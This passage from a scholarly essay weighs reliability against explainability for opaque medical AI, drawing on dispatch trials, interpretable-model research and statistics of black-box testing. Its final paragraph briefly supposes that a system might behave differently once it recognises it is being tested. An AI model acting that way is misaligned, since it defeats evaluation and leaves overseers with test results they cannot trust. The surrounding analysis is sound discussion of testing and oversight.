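If reliability is to replace explanation, people need some way to recognise it. Computational reliabilism is the view that an output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it, whether or not anyone can explain it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, imagine a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Medical staff may believe its results if it is right most of the time, and four kinds of evidence can show that it is:

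- tests against known solutions and experimental data
- checks that the results do not depend on quirks of the model
- the past successes and failures of the methods it uses
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma doubt that an explanation could show that a system is trustworthy. If a second program reports that a mole's size, shape and colour led the classifier to call it a melanoma, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against relying on post hoc explanations alone, but it does not apply to a model that people can read directly. Durán and Jongsma also accept transparency as a further sign of reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that transparency only moves the problem elsewhere.

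In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) sorts the indicators into three types. One of his examples is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and research papers and suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19.

| Type of indicator | What people examine | In the case of BenevolentAI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates, handling of data, choice of methods | A search method that had worked well on similar problems |
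| Scientific practice | Use of expert judgement and established knowledge | A map of known links between diseases, genes and drugs |
| Social construction of reliability | Whether other researchers test, dispute and accept the results | A debate about the drug's dangers for people with weak immune systems |

Durán wants all three because a system can be accurate without being reliable. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It had an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that the network's output would justify anyone in believing that a man is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network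 had no connection with research on either.

This seems right, and it shows that the error-rate argument assumes background knowledge. An error rate applies only to cases like those in the test, and people need that knowledge to judge which cases are alike. Nothing known about crime suggests that the pattern in these photographs would hold in others. Durán accordingly defines reliability as a tendency to give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, which is more than a good record. He also thinks a system can be reliable in some settings but not others. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, only a fraction of its recommendations matched the judgement of local doctors.

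The theory is less helpful when the indicators conflict. Durán admits that he has no general way to weigh them, and their importance varies with the setting and may change over time. Two hospitals could therefore agree on all the evidence about DERM and still disagree about whether it is reliable. He also accepts that a reliable algorithm will sometimes be wrong, so rare but serious errors remain a separate problem.

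Durán and Jongsma call reliability necessary but not sufficient for a doctor to act. They give the example of an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both could believe the prediction, and both would say they put safety first. A patient's values matter too, since some people would choose less suffering over a longer life. When DERM discharges a patient on its own, whoever set its threshold has already made the choice for her, without any discussion of her values.

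### Finding bias without an explanation

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning and that people usually want it as a means to something else. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) lists three such aims from her paper: to justify accepting an output, detect discrimination, and settle disagreements between a doctor and a machine. Krishnan thinks people can often achieve these aims by other means. For instance, an error rate can justify relying on a result, and a comparison of outcomes can show that a system treats one group worse than another.

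ProPublica's journalists found a racial disparity in COMPAS's errors by comparing outcomes, without knowing its secret formula. They also fitted a simple model to the scores, which suggested that COMPAS took race into account. Rudin thinks this was a mistake. Race is correlated with age and criminal record, so a program that ignores race can still produce scores that seem to depend on it. The attempted explanation may therefore have given the wrong cause, even though the disparity was real.

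Comparing outcomes also has limits. Somebody has to choose which groups to compare, and few people would have thought to compare pneumonia patients with and without chest pain. The outcome data must be sound too, because a biased record can make a biased program look accurate, as with predictive policing.

### Do people hold machines to a higher standard?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too. They suspect that people expect too much of machines because they overestimate how transparent other people can be. London points out that doctors often rely on associations they could not spell out, for example when they judge how a patient's age will affect a treatment. Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found in three experiments that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers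 than from algorithms. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports their explanation that people wrongly believe they understand how others decide.

A double standard could still be justified. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks the argument into two premises in order to reject it:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
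2. If so, it is a mistake to want them to be more transparent.

The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. It may be worth making both people and machines more transparent, or starting with whichever is easier to improve. Scale also matters, because a fault in DERM could affect patients at 18 trusts, while a dermatologist's blind spot affects one clinic. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard in some situations.

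But a higher standard need not require an explanation. A hospital can run a classifier on thousands of old photographs and measure its mistakes, which would be hard to do with a dermatologist. London counts this as an advantage of machines. It would therefore be reasonable to ask for stronger test results from a program than from a person.

*AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) compares opaque systems with experts. Most patients cannot follow a specialist's reasoning, but they can sensibly rely on it. This helps explain how a patient could reasonably trust DERM. The comparison is weaker for a hospital buying DERM, because another dermatologist can question a specialist's reasoning but nobody can question the network's. The hospital would have to rely on tests instead.

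### Explanations that only approximate the model

Post hoc explanations are meant to give reasons for an opaque model's outputs while keeping its accuracy. Babic and colleagues (2021), whose criticism Hatherley and colleagues summarise, call them "fool's gold". They think such explanations give people a false sense of understanding, because a second model produces them and only approximates the first. In one experiment, explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models.

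Rudin gives the example of a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced a network. For a photograph of a husky, the map meant to explain the label "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps showed which parts of the picture the network used, but not how it used them.

Rudin also argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model perfectly, people could use it instead of the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when. But an imperfect explanation can still be useful. Hatherley and colleagues reply that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false.

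Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues (2024), in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays with help from an AI system. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted parts of the image. They were more likely to follow it when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that other experiments found the opposite. Some explanations made people rely too much on the machine, and in one study people trusted empty explanations about as much as real ones. The evidence therefore does not support a general verdict on whether explanations help. An explanation method needs its own test for each use, and it adds "another layer of uncertainty" (*Data over dialogue*, 2025).

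The two sides also disagree about what an explanation is for. Hatherley and colleagues think an explanation can help a doctor justify a decision even if it doesn't describe how the model worked. They compare this to a manager who says he is rejecting a new computer system because there is no money for it, when he is really worried about his own job. Lack of money is a good reason to reject the system, but a colleague who found the money would still be refused. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen make a similar distinction. They argue that post hoc methods are supposed to give the reasons that led to an output but give, at most, reasons that would justify it. That may be enough for a dermatologist deciding whether to take a biopsy, but a developer trying to repair the classifier needs to know what caused the output.

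### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

London's warning about lethal prejudice applies only if the opaque model is more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that this must be so. Her best-known evidence is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. It predicts an arrest for

1. men aged 18 to 20;
2. people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences;
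3. anyone with more than three previous offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules did about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm found them by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules),

where *λ* is the accuracy that people are willing to give up to make the list one rule shorter. If *λ* is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when this removes at least one percentage point of error. Short models have a practical advantage too. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

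The comparison with COMPAS shows that courts do not need a secret formula, but it is rather weak evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it is opaque because it is secret, not because it is complex. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models predicted defaults just as well. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the methods differed by no more than 1% in performance. Being able to read the results helped her team more, because they could find and correct errors in the data.

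The pneumonia project offers evidence on both sides. In the 1990s the readable models were less accurate, sometimes by a wide margin. The newer model that Caruana and colleagues built is also readable. It calculates a patient's risk score as

baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + terms for a few pairs of features.

Each *f* is a curve that a doctor can look at and redraw if it is dangerous. The model had an AUC of 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on this data set, which puts them roughly level with the new model. Interpretable models may therefore have seemed less accurate partly because good methods for building them were lacking.

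Rudin offers a theoretical reason to expect more such results. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. They make up the set

*R* = {*f* : error(*f*) ≤ error of the best model + *ε*},

where *ε* is a small loss of accuracy. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Rudin suspects that it is often large, but she does not prove that it always contains a simple model, and finding one can take a lot of computation.

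Most of these examples use tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and previous arrests. Photographs are harder because a single pixel means little, and Savulescu and colleagues note that simple models are difficult to build for images and text. Rudin points to networks that identify a bird by comparing its head or feathers with parts of the training pictures. These networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. A user can see which parts the network matched, but the network also learned what counts as a match, so the user may not know why it treats two parts as similar. Interpretable mole classifiers may be possible, but success with arrest records is weak evidence for that.

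Rudin proposes that governments forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. London objects only to sacrificing accuracy, so his argument doesn't count against either rule. The milder rule would also show how much accuracy is at stake, which people need to know before debating whether to give it up.

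The difficult case is an opaque model that is somewhat more accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reverse London's charge and say that preferring such a model may itself be a lethal prejudice, because patients may benefit less from it than from an interpretable one. That could happen if doctors ignored correct results that they could not check. A slightly higher AUC does not guarantee that fewer patients will die, and Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, also denies that a measured trade-off between accuracy and interpretability directly implies a conflict between the values behind them.

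### Intellectual debt

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain is less comfortable than London with the example of aspirin. Chemists discovered the drug in 1897, but an explanation of how it works came only in 1995. In *Intellectual Debt* (2022), he compares using an answer before knowing why it works to taking out a loan. He thinks such loans are often worthwhile, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew its mechanism. But he worries about what happens as the debts accumulate.

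Doctors learn little from a trial of one drug about how it will combine with others. If they know how two drugs work, they can sometimes predict that the combination will be dangerous. Otherwise, somebody has to test the combination, or the danger will be discovered only when patients are harmed. Opaque programs that act on each other's outputs present the same problem. Ten programs have 45 pairs to test and a hundred have 4,950, not counting larger groups.

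Zittrain's example is a used biology book whose price the biologist Michael Eisen followed on Amazon in 2011, when the cheapest copy cost more than $1.7 million. One seller set its price each day at 99.83% of a rival's price. The rival, which probably did not own a copy and planned to buy one if a customer ordered it, charged 127.059% of the first seller's price. Each rule made sense alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 (0.9983 × 1.27059) every round. At that rate, a $50 book would pass $1.7 million after 44 rounds.

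Neither rule was opaque, so requiring each seller to explain its pricing would not have prevented the problem, but a maximum price would have. The example therefore supports limits on outputs, and Robbins's view that people should judge a whole system as well as its parts, more than it supports requiring explanations. Understanding was useful afterwards, when Eisen worked out both rules from a few days of prices, which would have been much harder with two neural networks.

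Limits are also harder to set when systems interact and nobody is in charge of them all. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped more than $1 trillion off the main US share indices for 36 minutes. A trading firm could specify its own program completely and still not know how its competitors' programs would respond. Zittrain proposes a public "balance sheet" that records where people rely on unexplained answers, and wants academics to have access to the data and algorithms behind widely used systems. They could then look for explanations where mistakes would matter most, such as in health care, rather than for machine-made pizza recipes.

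## Do accurate opaque systems improve results once people use them?

An opaque program interacts with the people who use it as well as with other programs. They can ignore a correct result or accept a wrong one, so an accurate program does not always lead to better decisions. Robbins pays little attention to this, although it matters a great deal for one of his own examples, a program that listens to emergency calls. It tells the operator whether the conversation sounds like a cardiac arrest, in which someone's heart has stopped beating. Robbins calls the machine acceptable because its function is clear and it has only two outputs. People can therefore list everything that might happen without knowing how the program works:

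| Output | Someone is having a cardiac arrest | Nobody is having a cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | The warning may help to save a life | An ambulance may set out for nothing |
| "False" | The worst case, but no worse than the same call without the program | Nothing changes |

Robbins admits that needless ambulances are not ideal, but people who know about them can decide whether the program is worth the risk.

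The list leaves out what the operator does. A correct warning does not save anyone if the operator ignores it. When the program misses an arrest, the result is no worse than it would have been without the program only if the operator listens just as carefully while it is running. Both points depend on how the operator behaves, so a description of the program alone is not enough to settle them.

### A program that listens for cardiac arrest

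Copenhagen's emergency service has tested a program that does this job. Its dispatchers, who are nurses and paramedics, handle about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Fewer than 1% of the calls concern a cardiac arrest, and the dispatchers used to miss about a quarter of those. A dispatcher who recognises an arrest can tell the caller how to press on the patient's chest to keep the blood moving. The chance of survival falls by about 10% with every minute without this, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), an assessment by outside experts and the researchers behind the program.

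The program first turns speech into text with a neural network. Every second, another model uses everything the caller and dispatcher have said so far to calculate the probability of a cardiac arrest. The probability rises if the caller says the patient is unconscious, for example, and rises again if the caller mentions blue lips. If it passes a threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher doesn't see which phrases set off the alert, and nobody can explain how the program weighs them.

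An earlier version also used background sounds. People in cardiac arrest sometimes gasp, which is a strong sign of it, but the program confused gasping with passing buses and chairs scraping across a floor. The developers improved the program by restricting it to words, giving up some useful evidence to avoid false alarms.

### How many arrests, and how many false alarms?

The service ran a randomised trial from September 2018 to December 2019 (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*). The program processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned cardiac arrests. Its sensitivity was 85.0% and its specificity 97.4%, against 77.5% and 99.6% for the dispatchers. Applying these percentages to the number of calls gives the following approximate counts.

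| | Program | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | 944 | 860 |
| Arrests missed | 166 | 250 |
| False alarms among the other 167,939 calls | 4,366 | 672 |
| Positive predictive value | 944 ÷ 5,310 = 18% | 860 ÷ 1,532 = 56% |

The program missed a third fewer arrests than the dispatchers but raised more than six times as many false alarms. As with the moles, most alarms were false because the condition is rare: there were about 150 other calls for every arrest. (The counts are approximate. Blomberg and colleagues report 5,847 flagged calls in total, about 540 more than these percentages imply.)

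Blomberg and colleagues estimated the most the program could achieve by assuming that dispatchers obeyed every alert. Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. The increase would have been larger if dispatchers had not already sent a full emergency response to nearly two-thirds of the calls where the alert was false.

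It is hard to say whether this would be worthwhile. Fewer than one in ten people who have a cardiac arrest outside hospital generally survive, so recognising 54 more arrests would probably save a handful of lives. But an ambulance sent on a needless trip may reach someone else late, and prolonged chest compressions can break a healthy person's ribs. Robbins's list of outcomes is not enough to decide, because it leaves out how many needless ambulance trips there would be for each extra arrest recognised.

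### What dispatchers did with the alerts

The scenario in which dispatchers obeyed every alert was hypothetical. In the trial, whenever the program flagged a call, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. Under the protocol, dispatchers who saw an alert were supposed to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, but they could ignore it. The main comparison covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

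Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) with alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The alerts also did not make dispatchers faster, although the program recognised arrests about 20 seconds before they did, on average. Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared for those who did not see one.

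The alerts may still have helped. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts, runs from about 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point improvement, because the program had beaten dispatchers by about that much on old recordings. But dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the comparison, so following every alert could have added at most 9.5 points. If the observed gain of 2.6 points is real, dispatchers acted on about 27% of the alerts that could have helped them (2.6 ÷ 9.5).

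Dispatchers did so much better here than their overall sensitivity of 77.5% because the comparison included only arrests that the program had flagged, which were apparently easier to recognise. Zicari and colleagues report that the program missed the same patients as the dispatchers, but fewer of them. The numbers roughly fit this. If dispatchers recognised 90.5% of all 944 flagged arrests, they recognised 854 of them, nearly all of the 860 they recognised in total. The program therefore offered little help with the calls that were hardest for people, a weakness that its sensitivity does not show.

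### When no alert appears

Robbins's claim that a missed arrest leaves the caller no worse off is still untested. Only flagged calls entered the random draw, so the trial could not show whether dispatchers become less careful when no alert appears. Some notation helps to show what is missing. The share of arrests that dispatchers recognise with the program's help is

*d* + *u* × *c* − *q*,

where *d* is the share they would recognise alone, *u* is the share they would miss but the program flags, *c* is how often they act on such an alert, and *q* is the share they would have recognised alone but miss because they relied on the program. In Copenhagen *d* was about 77.5% and *u* about 7.5%, if the program really did catch everything that the dispatchers caught. With *c* at 27%, the program would add about 2 percentage points, or 23 of the 1,110 arrests. Robbins assumes that *q* is zero. If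 it were also 2 points, the benefit would disappear.

There are reasons to think that *q* was small. The program shows nothing when it doesn't detect a cardiac arrest. During the trial, a dispatcher could conclude very little from an empty screen, because the call might have been in the group without alerts or the program might not have been working, as happened with about a quarter of all calls. Also, if dispatchers recognised hardly any of the arrests that the program missed, relying on it would have made them miss few more. But the service began to use the program routinely in autumn 2020, before the trial's results came out, and an empty screen is more reassuring when dispatchers know that the program is running and would show them any alert.

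The researchers told Zicari and colleagues that the program missed more arrests when the caller had a heavy dialect, did not speak Danish or was not with the patient. The developers had trained it only on Danish calls, while some dispatchers also understand English or German. With any of these callers, a dispatcher may well recognise an arrest that the program misses, and relying on the program would then do harm. The trial provides little evidence about these callers, because its comparison could not include arrests that the program missed.

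A tighter specification could help here. If the program is meant only for calls in Danish that it can interpret, it should check that each call qualifies. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, suggest that the program detect speech it cannot interpret well enough, make no prediction, and notify the dispatcher. The dispatcher would then know that the screen was empty because the program had made no prediction. A similar filter stopped the Danish Business Authority's signature checker from judging pictures of toys.

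### Why did dispatchers ignore useful alerts?

Hildt points out that no study has investigated why the dispatchers did not follow the program. She thinks a lack of explanations could have contributed, along with poor training and too many false alarms. The false alarms alone might explain it. The service's roughly 65 dispatchers saw 2,122 of them during the trial, or about 33 each, so they had plenty of opportunity to learn that alerts are usually wrong. They rarely had a chance to see an alert correct them, since only about 30 alerts in the whole trial concerned arrests they would otherwise have missed (9.5% of 318). More than half of the dispatchers probably never received such an alert.

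Amann and colleagues put more weight on the lack of explanations. A dispatcher who disagrees with an alert has no further information about it, so she can only obey or ignore it. They suggest highlighting the phrases that most influenced the program. This might help if the dispatcher dismissed something important the caller said early on. But she has heard the same conversation, and would have to judge the highlighted phrases within seconds while talking to a frightened caller.

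Amann and colleagues also identify a difficulty with testing opaque systems. If the program cannot give reasons for its alerts, good trial results are the only grounds for using it. But a trial will produce good results only if the dispatchers already trust the program enough to act on those alerts. Blomberg and colleagues had introduced the program to the Copenhagen dispatchers at four staff meetings and let them try it for a month, but in hindsight they think they should have provided more education.

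*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* uses this kind of resistance as an argument for models that people can understand. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people keep rejecting an algorithm even after seeing it perform well. It is most common when people are experts, have seen the algorithm make mistakes, or find it opaque. All three were true of Copenhagen's dispatchers, so we can't tell from their behaviour how much the opacity mattered. Hatherley and his coauthors argue that designers have reason to prefer an interpretable system even if doctors' dislike of opaque ones is mere prejudice, since nobody benefits from a system that doctors refuse to use.

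As the notation above implies, a less accurate system could improve results more if people acted on its alerts more often. In Copenhagen the opaque program flagged 7.5% of arrests that dispatchers would have missed, and they acted on roughly a quarter of those alerts, for a gain of 2 points. If an interpretable program flagged only 5% but dispatchers acted on 60% of its alerts, the gain would be 3 points. The figures for the interpretable program are invented, and real ones are needed to support the argument. The argument fails wherever people are willing to follow an opaque program, or would be after training.

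### A Swedish trial in which dispatchers mostly followed the program

Researchers have seldom tested dispatch programs in live use, according to the 2026 review *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*. One recent trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), found an improvement. It covered situations in which an ambulance became free while several less urgent patients were waiting. A program estimated each patient's risk from the nurse's notes and the answers to standard questions. In about half of 1,245 such situations, chosen at random, the program showed the dispatcher which patient had the highest estimated risk.

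Ambulance crews later measured the patients' pulse, breathing and other vital signs, which showed who had been sickest. Dispatchers had chosen the sickest patient in 68.3% of situations with the program and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%, because the researchers counted ties as correct. The evidence for an improvement is weak. The researchers stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 situations, and they report that filling in the missing measurements with a different set of random numbers could make the result statistically insignificant. They also did not measure whether patients recovered.

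The dispatchers' behaviour is clearer. They sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest score 80.9% of the time when they could see the scores, and 54.0% when they could not. The program combined 2,367 variables using a large set of decision trees, so it was hardly easier to understand than the one in Copenhagen, although dispatchers could click for more information about an assessment. Evidently, opacity does not always stop people from acting on a program's advice. Perhaps dispatchers were more willing to do so here because the ambulance had to go to one of the patients anyway, whereas acting on a false alarm in Copenhagen meant sending a full emergency response unnecessarily. Neither trial tested that explanation.

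The Swedish dispatchers seem to have made results worse on average when they overruled the program. Spangler and colleagues calculated that the dispatchers would have chosen correctly in 72.2% of cases if they had always followed it. The display also showed whether the program's confidence was high or low. The program's first choice was right 78.5% of the time when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low, but dispatchers followed it about equally often in both cases.

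### Too little reliance and too much

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman (2026) generalizes this problem in *Accuracy is not all you need!* He argues that in high-stakes work, results usually depend on what a person does after seeing the system's output, so the system's accuracy does not determine them. People may rely too little on a good system or too much on a bad output, and explanations might help with both. Buijsman is responding to London, Durán and others, who defend opaque systems by pointing to their results, and he accepts for the sake of argument that only results matter.

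Buijsman's example of under-reliance is an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They answered once alone and again after seeing the answer of a system with 86% accuracy. He reports that they scored 55.5% alone and 53.9% with the system, and that they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. These figures are puzzling because there were only two possible answers, so switching at random in the other 28% of disagreements should have raised the score to about 64%. Either people switched mostly when the system was wrong, or its accuracy on the reviews they saw was well below 86%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people stick to their own answers than that seeing the system's answers makes them less accurate.

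People also seem to pay little attention to accuracy figures. Buijsman describes a study by Yin and colleagues (2019) in which participants who were told a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those told it was 60% accurate agreed with it 75% of the time. Stating an error rate in a specification may therefore do little to make people rely on a system to the right degree.

Dell'Acqua (2022) provides a good example of over-reliance. The study asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate. With the better system, they spent less time on each candidate and clicked on less information. Experience helped recruiters with the weaker system, because they were more inclined to think for themselves, but it hurt those with the better one.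 A hospital that replaced a mediocre classifier with a good one could in principle see the same decline.

More training may not help either. In 2023 researchers gave business consultants GPT-4, a language model, for a problem on which it tended to miss the context. Consultants who used it without training did 16% worse than those who worked without it, and those who had a short training session did 29% worse. Buijsman suspects that the trained group copied the model's answers more readily. If so, training can make people follow a system more without making them better at noticing when it is wrong. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the finding is still relevant to the Copenhagen researchers' hope that education would have solved their problem.

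Most of these experiments used short tasks, and several used members of the public recruited online. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often dermatologists or dispatchers will over-rely on a particular program. But the experiments show that people can rely on a program either too much or too little, so nobody can predict the final results from its accuracy alone.

### Which explanations help?

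There is only poor evidence that the common methods of explanation help people who rely on opaque systems badly. Researchers have shown people which features influenced an output most, or how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. Buijsman reports that neither method much improved people's performance or their judgment of when to rely on the system. The participants were also no better at predicting what the system would do next, so he concludes that the explanations had failed to make them understand it. In his view, the experiments are therefore weak evidence of what real understanding would achieve.

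That is reasonable, but it weakens the case for demanding explanations now. A hospital can only install explanation methods that already exist. If those methods do not give doctors any understanding, requiring them would add work without fixing the problem.

Some explanations have helped. Buijsman cites two studies, by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025), in which people received explanations designed to make the answers in a particular task easier to check. They relied less on wrong answers and performed better overall. In an experiment by Spatola (2024), people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it after its accuracy fell.

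An explanation of a puzzle's solution is useful because the reader can check whether the steps work, even if it doesn't describe what happened inside the chatbot. A dermatologist can't check the label "benign" this way, because a highlighted patch on a photograph doesn't prove that a mole is harmless. These studies therefore support giving explanations when an answer is easier to verify than to find, but they offer much less support for explaining a mole classifier or a cardiac arrest alert.

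Buijsman also argues that explanations help people correct a system's mistakes over time. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and engineers could guess the reason from the moon's shape and colour. Subtler mistakes may be harder to diagnose without knowing how the system works. He concedes that expecting explanations to lead to targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking, because engineers often have few ways to fix a neural network except to retrain it. Even if explanations don't improve results, they may still matter to people who want to contest a decision.

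### Testing people and programs together

A defender of opaque systems can accept nearly all of this. The Copenhagen trial was itself a black-box test of the dispatchers and the program together. The researchers compared the calls with the dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrests, and did not need to know how either the program or the dispatchers reached a conclusion. If such a trial shows that patients do better, the hospital has an error rate for the arrangement it will use, which already includes the effects of dispatchers' stubbornness and inattention.

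Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite all the difficulties, there is no objection to it on grounds of results, but he doubts that this will happen often when people have to accept or reject its output directly. His argument therefore counts against using accuracy figures for the program alone, but not against the error-rate argument if someone has measured the errors that remain when people use the program. Robbins should welcome that correction. He already insists that people judge a driverless car as a whole, and a dispatcher who responds to alerts is as much a part of the emergency service as the software is.

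The function in the specification would have to change from flagging calls to helping dispatchers recognise more cardiac arrests. The outputs would include the ambulances dispatchers send and the instructions they give. The boundaries would have to cover who the dispatchers are, how they were trained, and what the protocol requires after an alert. A result from Danish nurses and paramedics who could ignore an alert would be weak evidence of what would happen in a call centre whose staff had to obey it.

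Trials of this kind are slow. The Copenhagen researchers told Zicari and colleagues that a study of patients' survival would have needed several centres or about eight years, by which time the developers would probably have replaced the program. People's habits may also change. Swedish dispatchers followed the program about as often after nearly four years as at the beginning, which is reassuring, but Spatola's participants did not adjust when their chatbot got worse. A hospital would need to keep measuring the final decisions as well as the program's accuracy.

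### Jobs that an opaque system could do

Buijsman does not conclude that hospitals should ban opaque systems. He recommends avoiding systems whose output is the same as the final decision, or close to it, with a person merely checking. An opaque system can do other jobs, as long as people can explain the decision that matters without referring to it. He gives three examples:

- A program for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would help to decide between them. Doctors then make the diagnosis from the test results.
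- In a Swedish breast cancer screening study, one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either found something suspicious, the woman had further tests.
- A health insurer's program pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee examines every other claim without help from the program, and can explain any refusal.

These arrangements don't require a person to resolve disagreements with the system. The insurer's is the strongest example, because a claimant has no reason to complain about a payment, and the insurer can check a sample of payments for mistakes. The screening study found more cancers with less work for radiologists. The sepsis program is a weaker example, because a doctor who follows its suggestions may fail to order a test that it left out. Buijsman assumes that doctors will remain skilled at choosing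 tests, but relying too much on the program could erode that skill.

Buijsman would presumably advise against the Copenhagen program because its alert is close to the final decision. But the protocol told dispatchers to repeat two questions after an alert, so a dispatcher could justify her decision by the caller's answers without mentioning the program. This seems to be what he wants, yet it did not produce a significant improvement. Even if a well-chosen role makes decisions easier to explain, a trial is needed to show whether it improves them. Letting either the program or the dispatcher trigger a full response, as in the screening study, would again mean an estimated 54 more arrests and 1,519 more ambulances. Someone would still have to persuade the dispatcher to give instructions over the phone.

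DERM acts alone when it discharges a patient, the decision that can kill her if it is wrong, whereas the insurer lets its program act alone only when it decides in the claimant's favour. No dermatologist reviews the cases DERM discharges, so none can ignore its result or trust it too much, and its measured error rate applies directly to those patients.

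## How much testing shows that a system keeps to its specification?

Researchers measured DERM's error rate on a limited number of patients. With more patients, they might have found more mistakes or a new kind of mistake. A black-box test uses only a system's inputs and outputs, so testers can run it on an opaque system as easily as on any other. How much the test shows depends on how many cases they try and where those cases come from.

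### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that one use does not affect the next. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails once in 100 uses will pass ten tests about 90% of the time, so ten passes say very little. Testers usually want enough tests that an unacceptable system would have only a 5% chance of passing them all:

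(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, after *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, they need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

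If the system does fail during the tests, they can still make the same claim, but they need more tests.

| Failures seen in *n* tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Tests needed to claim "at most 1 in 10,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 78,000 |

The algorithm in the PROVE-AI study missed 3 of 95 melanomas. The last row gives an upper limit of about 8% on its miss rate, so its true sensitivity could be as low as 92%, below the investigators' target of 95%.

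For skin cancer these numbers are manageable. Catching 59 cancers in a row shows that a classifier misses no more than one in 20, but only for the mixture of patients in the test. A hospital that wants the same assurance for patients with dark skin needs to test the classifier on 59 cancers from those patients, and on another 59 for any other group it cares about. Showing that a classifier misses at most one cancer in 10,000 would take far more testing, with 30,000 confirmed cancers, or about half a million referrals if 6% of them are cancers.

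The tests also have to be independent. Ten photographs of each of 3,000 moles count as fewer than 30,000 independent tests, because a classifier that gets one photograph of a mole wrong will probably get the others wrong too. And the system has to behave the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test.

### One failure in a billion hours

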